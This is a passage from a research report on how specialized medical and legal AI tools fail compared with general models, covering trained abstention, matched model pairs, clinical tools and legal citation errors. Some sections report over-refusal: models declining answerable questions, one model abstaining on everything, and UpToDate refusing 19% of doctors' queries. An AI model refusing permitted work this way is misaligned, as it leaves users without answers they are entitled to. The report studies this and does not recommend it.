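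Lei and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. They trained two models on 1,000 proper requests and 1,000 off-topic ones, drawn from ten invented roles. Gemma-3 27B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 94% to 54%, though it refused more disguised ones. Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 60% to 3%. Both models accepted more proper requests than before. The training task was harder than Yunis and colleagues', because the models had to follow whichever role the instructions described instead of keeping to one fixed job. Even so, a developer would hardly expect training on a thousand correct refusals to make a model refuse fewer plain off-topic questions.

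### Does learned abstention carry over to new subjects?

A model limited to one job is supposed to refuse off-topic questions because it isn't allowed to answer them, even though it may well know the answers. A model should also abstain when it doesn't know the answer or when the question lacks the information needed to answer it. In all these cases, developers can train the model on only some questions and must hope that the behavior carries over to others.

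Instructions alone do little to make general models abstain when they are unsure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is about 83% when λ is 5 and 99% when λ is 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time, whatever the penalty.

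The researchers then used these points as the reward in training. They trained one small model for each penalty on short medical exam questions, and tested the models on another medical exam with long descriptions of patients. With no penalty, the model answered every question on the new exam and was right 52.5% of the time. With a penalty of 2, it answered 26% of the questions and was right on 72.8% of those. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 5.6% and was right on 85.7% of those. The results on the original exam were similar, so the learned caution carried over to a new format. But both exams were about medicine, and the most cautious model left nearly all the questions unanswered.

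In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a wider mixture of questions, some of them unanswerable because they omit a necessary fact or assume something false. On a test built from the same sources as the training data, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 9% to 68%. On two tests from other sources, it rose from 30% to 40% and from 82% to 91%. The test that started at 82% had little room for improvement, but the one that started at 30% had plenty, and its gain was only a sixth of the gain on the first test. After training, the model also wrongly declined slightly more answerable questions.

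In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of what happens when the subject changes. They trained models on questions about who held a position or relationship at a given time, some of which had no answer in the accompanying text. They then tested the models on subjects unrelated to dates. The table shows how fine-tuning changed Qwen2.5 7B's abstentions.

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before | After | Extra correct abstentions | Extra wrong abstentions |
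|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 13% | 69% | 869 | 311 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7% | 17% | 25 | 32 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 3% | 14% | 26 | 90 |

The training helped a great deal on SQuAD, probably because those questions also require deciding whether a passage contains the answer. On the other two tests, the model abstained more often but got little better at judging when it should, adding more wrong abstentions than correct ones.

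Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had a worse side effect. It made a model with 1.5 billion parameters more accurate than GPT-4o on the questions about time, but the share of unanswerable SQuAD questions the model declined fell from 83% to less than 1%. Testing its accuracy on the training subject would not have revealed this. The mix of training questions also matters. When 12% of the questions were unanswerable, the model largely ignored the option to abstain, and when Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything.

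Earlier work is consistent with this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that trained abstention carries over poorly between subjects and that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it.

Part of what a model learns may carry over to new data even if its decisions become less reliable. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes a probe that uses the internal activity of a seven-billion-parameter model to decide whether to answer a question or abstain, and what to answer. On a set of questions unlike the one it was trained on, the probe's abstention score separated unanswerable from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.93. But trained abstention did no better overall than giving the model "not enough information" as an option, because the probe's answers were worse on the new questions and its rule for abstaining no longer fitted. Similarly, a hospital sepsis alarm can rank patients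 well at a new site but still need a different threshold there.

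## Medical language models compared with general ones

Most medical language models are general ones that developers have trained further on research articles, treatment guidelines or exam questions. If specialized systems fail more predictably, a medical model should fail more predictably than the general model it came from.

Comparing such pairs is more informative than ranking whatever models are available. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* ranked a mix of medical and general models. Apart from Google's MedGemma 27B, which often came second, the medical models did no better than several general ones. But the two groups also differed in age, size and design, so the ranking isn't evidence that medical training fails, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing a matched pair removes most of these differences, as matching on audiobook scores did for Whisper.

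### Accuracy before and after medical training

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended a 2024 study and compared ten medical language models with the models they were adapted from, mostly versions of Meta's Llama. A model's score can depend heavily on a prompt's wording and worked examples, and a prompt that suits a medical model may not suit its original. The researchers therefore searched for the best prompt for each model. They also tested whether each difference was statistically significant. Most of the medical models did not consistently beat their originals. When the researchers used one shared prompt and no significance test, medical training looked more useful than it was.

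Eight of their 22 question sets came from clinical notes, the records that doctors write about patients. The tasks included working out what an abbreviation meant and whether a note showed that the patient had diabetes. Most of the medical models had learned mainly from published articles and exam questions, and some of the notes are available only under a data use agreement, so the models had probably not seen them. Notes are also written very differently from articles, with more grammatical mistakes.

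With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better than the general model it was built from in 26.7% of comparisons on clinical notes and significantly worse in 56.7%. The rest were ties. When Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the task being tested, the medical models had a small advantage on medical knowledge questions, averaging 1.6 percentage points, but none on clinical notes.

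This comes close to testing the models at their boundary. Anyone who knew they had been trained on articles could have guessed they would gain less on notes, but probably not that they would do worse than the models they were adapted from in more than half of the comparisons. The study measured only accuracy, so a hospital can't use it to predict which notes a medical model will misread.

Several newer medical models have done better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, six of them medical, on 30 medical benchmarks. The table shows five of the medical models alongside the original models they were built from. The scores are average win rates, based on how often a model beats the others, on the 19 benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

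| Medical model | Win rate | Original | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B | 0.603 |

MedGemma's gains are the clearest. Baichuan-M2's gain may not come from medical training, because it had also learned to reason before answering and its original had not. The paper gives two sets of figures for AntAngelMed, and in the other set the model scores almost the same as its original (0.489 against 0.487). Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its original on these benchmarks but clearly above it on open-ended questions, where other language models judged the answers (0.568 against 0.516).

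Warner and colleagues used the same prompt for every model on each benchmark, a practice Jeong and colleagues had criticized, so some of the gains might shrink if each model had its own best prompt. Warner and colleagues also left out older medical models, which they considered outdated. Jeong and colleagues' test is therefore stricter, but Medmarks is a better guide to recent models.

Medmarks also measures accuracy rather than predictability, but Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models, like small ones, were more likely to ignore instructions about how to format an answer. A strict grading program would mark a correct answer wrong if it came in an unexpected form, so the researchers wrote a more tolerant one. A hospital whose software reads a model's answers automatically would have to make that software similarly tolerant.

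Medical training doesn't necessarily make a model much worse outside medicine. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma did only slightly worse than Gemma 3 models of the same size on general benchmarks, although many other medical models do poorly on nonmedical tasks.

### What kinds of errors medical training adds and removes

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the errors of one matched pair in more detail. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, and UltraMedical, a version of it with medical fine-tuning, two tests on terms from hospital records. In the first, the model chose a term's definition from five similar ones. In the second, it decided whether a term was jargon, which the prompt defined as a term a layperson is unlikely to understand.

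The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the jargon test, where guessing would score 50%, the general model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%.

The general model was also better calibrated on both tests. Calibration directly measures how well a model's confidence warns users of likely errors. UltraMedical was overconfident, especially in its high-confidence answers, which users are least likely to check.

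The two models disagreed on 565 of the 2,990 terms in the jargon test.

| | UltraMedical wrong | General model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 368 | 197 |
| Called an ordinary term jargon | 367 | 1 |
| Missed a term that was jargon | 1 | 196 |
| Average gap between the scores of the two answers | 3.04 | 1.64 |

UltraMedical wrongly labeled words such as "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. The general model sometimes missed everyday words that have a special meaning in medicine. The last row shows each model's confidence in its wrong answers. With two possible answers, a gap of 3.04 corresponds to a confidence of about 95%, and a gap of 1.64 to about 84%.

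In 563 of the 565 disagreements, UltraMedical answered "jargon" and the general model did not. The two models' errors in these cases therefore lean in opposite directions, but one change can explain both, because UltraMedical behaves much like the general model with a lower threshold for calling something jargon. The general model doesn't necessarily have the opposite bias, and Keng and Sun describe its errors across the whole test as roughly balanced.

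The published accuracies also imply that both models were wrong on about 1,035 of the same terms, which is about three-quarters of UltraMedical's errors. Nearly all of its other errors were of a single kind. Someone who had studied the general model's errors could therefore predict UltraMedical's fairly well, even though UltraMedical was less accurate and gave worse warning of its errors.

The jargon test's labels may be unreliable. Every term, including the "ordinary" ones, came from a list that experts had marked as hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabeled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to an everyday one in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Some of UltraMedical's 367 false alarms may therefore be terms that many patients don't understand. The definition test doesn't use these labels, so it gives stronger evidence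 of overconfidence.

Keng and Sun traced part of the bias to a few model components that push it toward the answer "jargon". Adjusting how much each component counted raised UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon test from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by one point, as you would expect if it had no such bias. But this is only one pair of models, and their training may have differed in ways unrelated to medicine.

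Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, got a more favorable result with a different kind of training. They trained three general models further on 7.3 million German web documents about medicine. This weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers blended each model's new weights with its original ones. Average accuracy on four sets of German medical exam questions rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral 7B, from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 71.9% to 74.9% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

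GPT-4.1 checked each model's answers to 216 medical questions for faults. After medical training, both smaller models produced fewer hallucinations, omissions, contradictions and overconfident statements, but their answers were longer. The number of Mistral 7B's answers that mixed languages rose from 12 to 207, while Qwen2.5 7B showed no such change. Typos fell from 118 to 41 in Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 85 to 125 in Mistral 7B. The largest model's faults hardly changed. Its exam scores rose after medical training, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred the answers it gave before that training.

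The longer answers were foreseeable because the training documents were wordy. The same documents and method produced language mixing in one small model but not the other, so the mixing was not foreseeable. It is easy to notice, though, and a hospital would discover it in its first few trials. After the training, Mistral 7B made fewer silent errors and far more obvious ones.

These results don't directly contradict Keng and Sun's finding of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 judged overconfidence from the wording of the answers, whereas Keng and Sun compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy. Training can make a model's wording more cautious while leaving its probabilities badly calibrated.

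Doll and colleagues also tested BioMistral, an older medical model trained mainly on English articles. It scored below all three general models on three of the four German tests. A buyer who knew the language of its training data could have predicted its poor results in German.

A paper on *GastroGPT*, a language model customized for gastroenterology, offers rare evidence on the consistency of a specialized system. Specialists rated answers from GastroGPT and three general models on ten simulated cases, without knowing which model had written them. GastroGPT averaged 8.1 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.8. GPT-4, Google's Bard and an early Claude averaged 5.2 to 7.0, with standard deviations of 2.7 to 3.3. GastroGPT was therefore less likely to give a very poor answer. But ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary, and the general models are now very old. Users also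 can't predict from low variation which answers will be poor.

The length of a model's reasoning may be a more practical warning sign. In Medmarks, models that reason before answering typically wrote more on the questions they got wrong, regardless of their size or maker. Warner and colleagues think this is because harder questions lead to more reasoning. They did not measure how well length separates right answers from wrong ones, or whether it does so better for medical models than for general ones.

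### OpenEvidence and UpToDate against general models

Doctors are more likely to use a commercial product than any of the models above. OpenEvidence, launched in 2022, is valued at $17 billion, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate Expert AI draws on the publisher's medical reference work. Both products are built on language models and look up medical sources before answering. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note that such tools are often described as safer or more reliable than general models. The researchers, based at the hospital system NYU Langone, tested two of these tools.

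These are not matched pairs, because the companies don't disclose how their systems work. A difference in quality could come from the underlying model, the medical sources, the instructions or the layout of the answers.

The study changed considerably before Nature Medicine published it in June 2026, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The first version used 500 medical exam questions and 500 health prompts from the HealthBench benchmark. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that its GPT-4.1 was the only grader, and that its GPT-5 was among the top scorers. Both sets of questions were public, so they might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but queried the general models through a programming interface, and no doctor had judged any of the answers.

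In response, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three language models from different companies. They also added a test using 100 queries that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. Twelve doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three doctors scoring each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

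| | Average rating | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 doctors ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results. The doctors found no significant difference in how often the systems produced harmful content or hallucinations. But the test used only 100 queries, so it could easily miss a difference in rare harms. If one system gave harmful advice 1% of the time and another 3%, the expected counts would be one and three harmful answers.

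The doctors agreed much less about individual answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on each quality was between 0.10 and 0.20, although when they disagreed, their ratings usually differed by only one point. Their ratings are good enough to rank systems by average score, but they would be a poor basis for testing whether someone can predict which answers will be bad, because the doctors often wouldn't agree on which ones were.

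The companies strongly disputed the results (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). OpenEvidence asked Nature Medicine for a retraction and a public apology. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it because the researchers had published only examples of the 100 queries.

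In a LinkedIn post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence also argued that the general models had already been trained on the benchmark questions. This criticism is fair for the public benchmarks but doesn't apply to the 100 private queries. The researchers eventually agreed with a reviewer that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that doctors' overall impressions would favor the general models because their writing is more fluent.

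### A study with the opposite result

Later in June 2026, a second group of physicians preferred OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,156 comparisons by 149 physicians on 620 questions that other physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In each comparison, a physician saw two answers to a question in their own specialty, without the systems' names, and chose the better one or called them equal.

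The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence had a smaller advantage among the rest.

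Two of the results are hard to interpret. OpenEvidence's largest advantage, 38.8 points, was on the quality of its sources, but the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only by what the text said about them. On accuracy, every system did better when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time.

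Each study took its real-life questions from users of the kind of tool that won. Doctors may ask a hospital's GPT different questions than they ask OpenEvidence, and each tool may suit the questions its own users ask. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also won when Feng and colleagues used HealthBench questions, with a win difference of +14.1 on accuracy. Using language models as graders doesn't explain the conflict either. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same answers, the models generally also ranked OpenEvidence first, though they ranked the rest differently than the physicians did.

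Another possible cause is how the researchers collected the answers they showed to doctors. In the Nature Medicine study, OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84. The researchers got its answers through the website, whereas Feng and colleagues used a programming interface because copying text from the website can damage its formatting or cut it short. The studies also used different versions of most of the systems.

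Both studies measured the average quality of answers, as rated by doctors, but not whether anyone could predict which answers would be bad. Some doctors already act on such predictions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, answers and ratings, so someone could test whether this rule works.

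### Refusals, omissions and citations

The Nature Medicine study does contain some evidence on whether failures come with a warning and what form they take. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, far more than OpenEvidence or the general models. This fits the stated aims of its owner, Wolters Kluwer. In *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), published a month before the study, the company warned that high scores can hide unsafe failures and said that clinical AI should acknowledge when there is no answer.

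A refusal is a clear warning, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether UpToDate refused the queries it would have got wrong. It may instead have refused those that its reference work doesn't cover. The refusals also make its low average rating hard to interpret. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest rating, UpToDate's other answers must have averaged about 3.7, as good as the general models'. If they left refusals out, its answers were worse than the general models'. OpenEvidence rarely refused, so its refusal rate was closer to the general models' than to UpToDate's.

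A reviewer also asked for an analysis of error types, so the researchers went back to the doctors' notes on low ratings and sorted the faults into categories. The table leaves out refusals and combines incomplete content and missing safety information as "something missing".

| Faults noted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 12 | 6 | 9 | 27 | 11 |
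| Hard to follow | 1 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| Factual error | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Unsupported claim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Omissions made up 56% of the faults noted for the three general models and 53% for the two clinical tools. The main difference in the kind of fault was that doctors found OpenEvidence's answers hard to follow, which readers can see for themselves. An omission is much harder to notice, because a doctor who doesn't already know that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy won't notice that the warning is missing. These numbers are only a rough guide because the notes were optional, one note could count in several categories, and the researchers chose the categories after reading the notes.

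Looking up sources seems to prevent invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. The study confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but it did not check whether the cited articles support what OpenEvidence wrote. A doctor would find that kind of error harder to catch than an invented reference, because it requires reading the article instead of just searching for it.

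## Legal research tools compared with ChatGPT

Unsupported citations are also a problem in legal research, where a court can punish a lawyer who misstates a case. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both now sell specialized systems that answer questions from their collections of cases and statutes.

### How retrieval should confine errors

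These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. Typically, the company converts every passage in its collection into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a lawyer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the passages that match it most closely. It then gives the question and the passages to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Retrieval lets the model take a detail such as the year of an obscure case from a document, whereas a model relying only on its training may give a plausible but wrong year.

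If every step worked, the tool would fail only when its collection lacked the answer, and it could then report that it had found nothing. The companies promised roughly this. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool would answer from reliable sources or not at all.

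The study, led from Stanford University, found that legal research tools can fail at several points. The software may fetch the wrong document. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The model may also misread the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. A tool may also rely on law that has since changed. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a California case as valid and cited the decision that had overturned it. Finally, a tool may leave a false premise in the question uncorrected. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct a user who wrongly believed that Justice Ginsburg hadn't joined the decision legalizing same-sex marriage.

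The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what went wrong. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. The columns can add up to more than 100% because a hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
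| Authority that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common errors were in finding sources, while Westlaw's were in interpreting them. A lawyer who had learned to distrust Lexis+ AI's choice of cases would therefore be watching for the wrong problem in Westlaw.

### Refusing and erring in the Stanford study

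Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before testing the tools. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as how one appeals court interprets a law. Thirty were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no sources for its main claims.

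| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave fewer than half as many complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong. Its many incomplete answers prevented some errors, but they probably resulted more from its small collection than from any ability to recognize its own mistakes. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

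GPT-4, which answered without any documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But it also attempted more questions than Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, and the answers those two gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison with Westlaw is especially interesting because its tool appears to run on GPT-4. It isn't a fully controlled comparison, though, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have discouraged it from refusing.

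The type of question did not predict well where the tools would fail. Hallucinations were only slightly more common on questions about a particular place or time than on general ones. The tools were most accurate on false-premise questions, which the researchers had included because earlier language models tended to accept such premises. This was partly due to the scoring, which counted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources as correct only on these questions.

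The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the results don't cover the companies' later products, Protégé and CoCounsel. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates aren't estimates for everyday use.

The study's explanation of why these errors are hard to notice still applies. As with OpenEvidence's citations, a quick search is enough to catch an invented source, but the reader has to open a real one to see whether it has been misused. In law, even reading the case may not be enough, because a later court may have overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for judging legal answers by whether the source supports the claim in the relevant court and on the relevant date, not just by whether the source exists.

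Westlaw's answers sometimes included a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to cases marked as bad law after the model has written its answer. If so, this safeguard would remove the citations that lawyers need to check the claims most likely to be wrong.

### ChatGPT against three legal tools

By 2025 ChatGPT could also look for sources before answering, by searching the web. *VLAIR* (2025), a report from Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared it with three smaller legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with a group of lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions, and Vals AI later dropped one because it contained an error. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

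All four products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average of the legal tools. The legal tools scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT cited better sources in only one category, questions that needed the latest information, probably because the legal tools often search only their own databases.

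The products rarely warned that they couldn't answer. Midpage gave 11 non-responses (three caused by technical faults), ChatGPT eight, Counsel Stack four (all caused by technical faults) and Alexi two. That is 1% to 5.5% of the questions, depending on the product, while the products lost about a fifth of the available points for accuracy, so most of the lost points must have come from answers that looked normal. ChatGPT's non-responses were less clear-cut, because it would report that it couldn't find a particular law or judgment and then answer from memory. These answers sometimes earned partial credit, but a hurried reader might overlook the warning.

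Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing from the study. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one large company took part and then kept its results private, which the rules allowed. The published scores may therefore make legal tools as a group look better than they are. The study also left out research for court filings, where chatbots have caused the most trouble.

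Specialized legal tools and general models are also becoming harder to separate. In May 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which connects its general model to Westlaw, Practical Law and CoCounsel, according to Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026). A lawyer may now use a general model to search the same collections that a specialized one searches.

### Questions that span several states

Vals AI found an apparent boundary at questions about more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these 14 questions averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. The legal tools and the lawyers all did worse on them, but ChatGPT did not. However, 14 questions are so few that a product that normally scores 78% would average 5.6 points lower on them if it scored zero on one.

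Only one question required a survey of all 50 states, and the participants fell short on it in different ways. Counsel Stack ran out of time. Alexi summarized a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers but cited weak sources. Vals AI suggested that tools designed for such surveys should do much better.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the two absent market leaders, both of which advertise 50-state surveys. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contains a particular provision. They took the correct answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop. The first row of the table comes from an earlier study and shows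 the best general model with ordinary retrieval.

| | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Both commercial tools were less accurate than the general model. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. For example, it wrongly reported that 20 states could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, often because it had found a law about deducting child support. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error and missed most of the provisions. A user who knew this would check Westlaw's "yes" answers and Lexis's "no" answers, but the companies' advertising doesn't mention either tendency.

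Lexis+ AI also gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of using the 50-state survey that LexisNexis advertises for this job, half of its 24 answers changed, and its accuracy on them rose from 66% to 83%.

Some of the comparison is unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question. The government's survey also contained mistakes. When STARA reported a provision missing from the survey, it was right in 135 of 181 cases, and counting those as correct raises its accuracy to 92%. The researchers checked only a small sample of such cases for the other tools. Westlaw AI was right in five of 47 and Lexis+ AI in three of eight, so correcting the survey would probably help Westlaw AI much less than STARA.

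STARA's misses are easier to predict. It searches only statutes, so it can't find rules that exist only in regulations. To save computing time, it uses keyword filters, which can discard a provision with unusual wording before it reaches the model. Two types of question accounted for 24 of its 69 misses, and the researchers attribute many of them to varied wording. Someone who knows how the filter works can anticipate this kind of failure, but not every state where it will happen.

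Multi-state questions were therefore known to be difficult before the 2026 tests, and the earlier study had found that leading general models also did poorly on the same questions. But neither company presented such questions as a boundary of its product. A lawyer who relied on a 50-state survey would have been using the product as advertised, much as Waymo's cars were within their declared conditions when they passed school buses.

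### Errors that reach the courts

Courts now see both invented cases and misused real ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer used a specialized tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, to draft his appeal briefs. The court became suspicious when it saw that one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". All three citations it questioned were to real authorities, but the quotations were invented. The briefs also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld it. The lawyer had worked on the first draft for six hours without catching these errors. The court removed him from the case, refused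 to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It also cited the Stanford study, which had described the same kind of mistake, stating the opposite of a holding, two years earlier.

In June 2025, another lawyer filed a brief in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real ones. He said he had cross-checked his citations with tools including vLex, a legal research service with some AI functions, and that they hadn't flagged the mistakes. His client lost the case because he then filed more false citations, and federal judge Katherine Polk Failla responded with a default judgment. She found his explanations unconvincing, so the case is weak evidence about vLex.

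We can't tell from these cases which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each. Afane and colleagues note that most of the incidents known when they wrote involved general chatbots, but lawyers may also use those more often. Newer general models haven't solved the problem either. Demir cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently.

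### When the right case is missing

A tool that can't find a supporting case should report that it found none instead of citing the closest one. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to choose that case's holding, or legal conclusion, from several options. For 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these".

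He compared six general language models with four decision models. A decision model is also built on a large language model, but it returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The decision models aren't specialized in law, but their narrow output prevents them from inventing a case or a quotation. The table shows three models of each kind.

| | Accuracy when the right holding is always listed | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing | Answered "none" when the right one was listed |
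|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general) | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (general) | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (general) | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Jev (decision) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate when the right holding was always available, but pplx-decider was much more likely to choose a wrong one when it wasn't. Jev made this mistake least often but rejected the right holding about a quarter of the time. A narrow output therefore didn't reliably prevent wrong citations. Its main advantage was that its probabilities could serve as a warning. The probability of "none" distinguished passages that had a right holding from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89, so a law firm could choose its own balance between wrong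 citations and unnecessary checks. Demir ran the general models at their lowest reasoning settings and didn't ask them for a confidence score in the main test, so they may be able to give better warnings than this comparison suggests.

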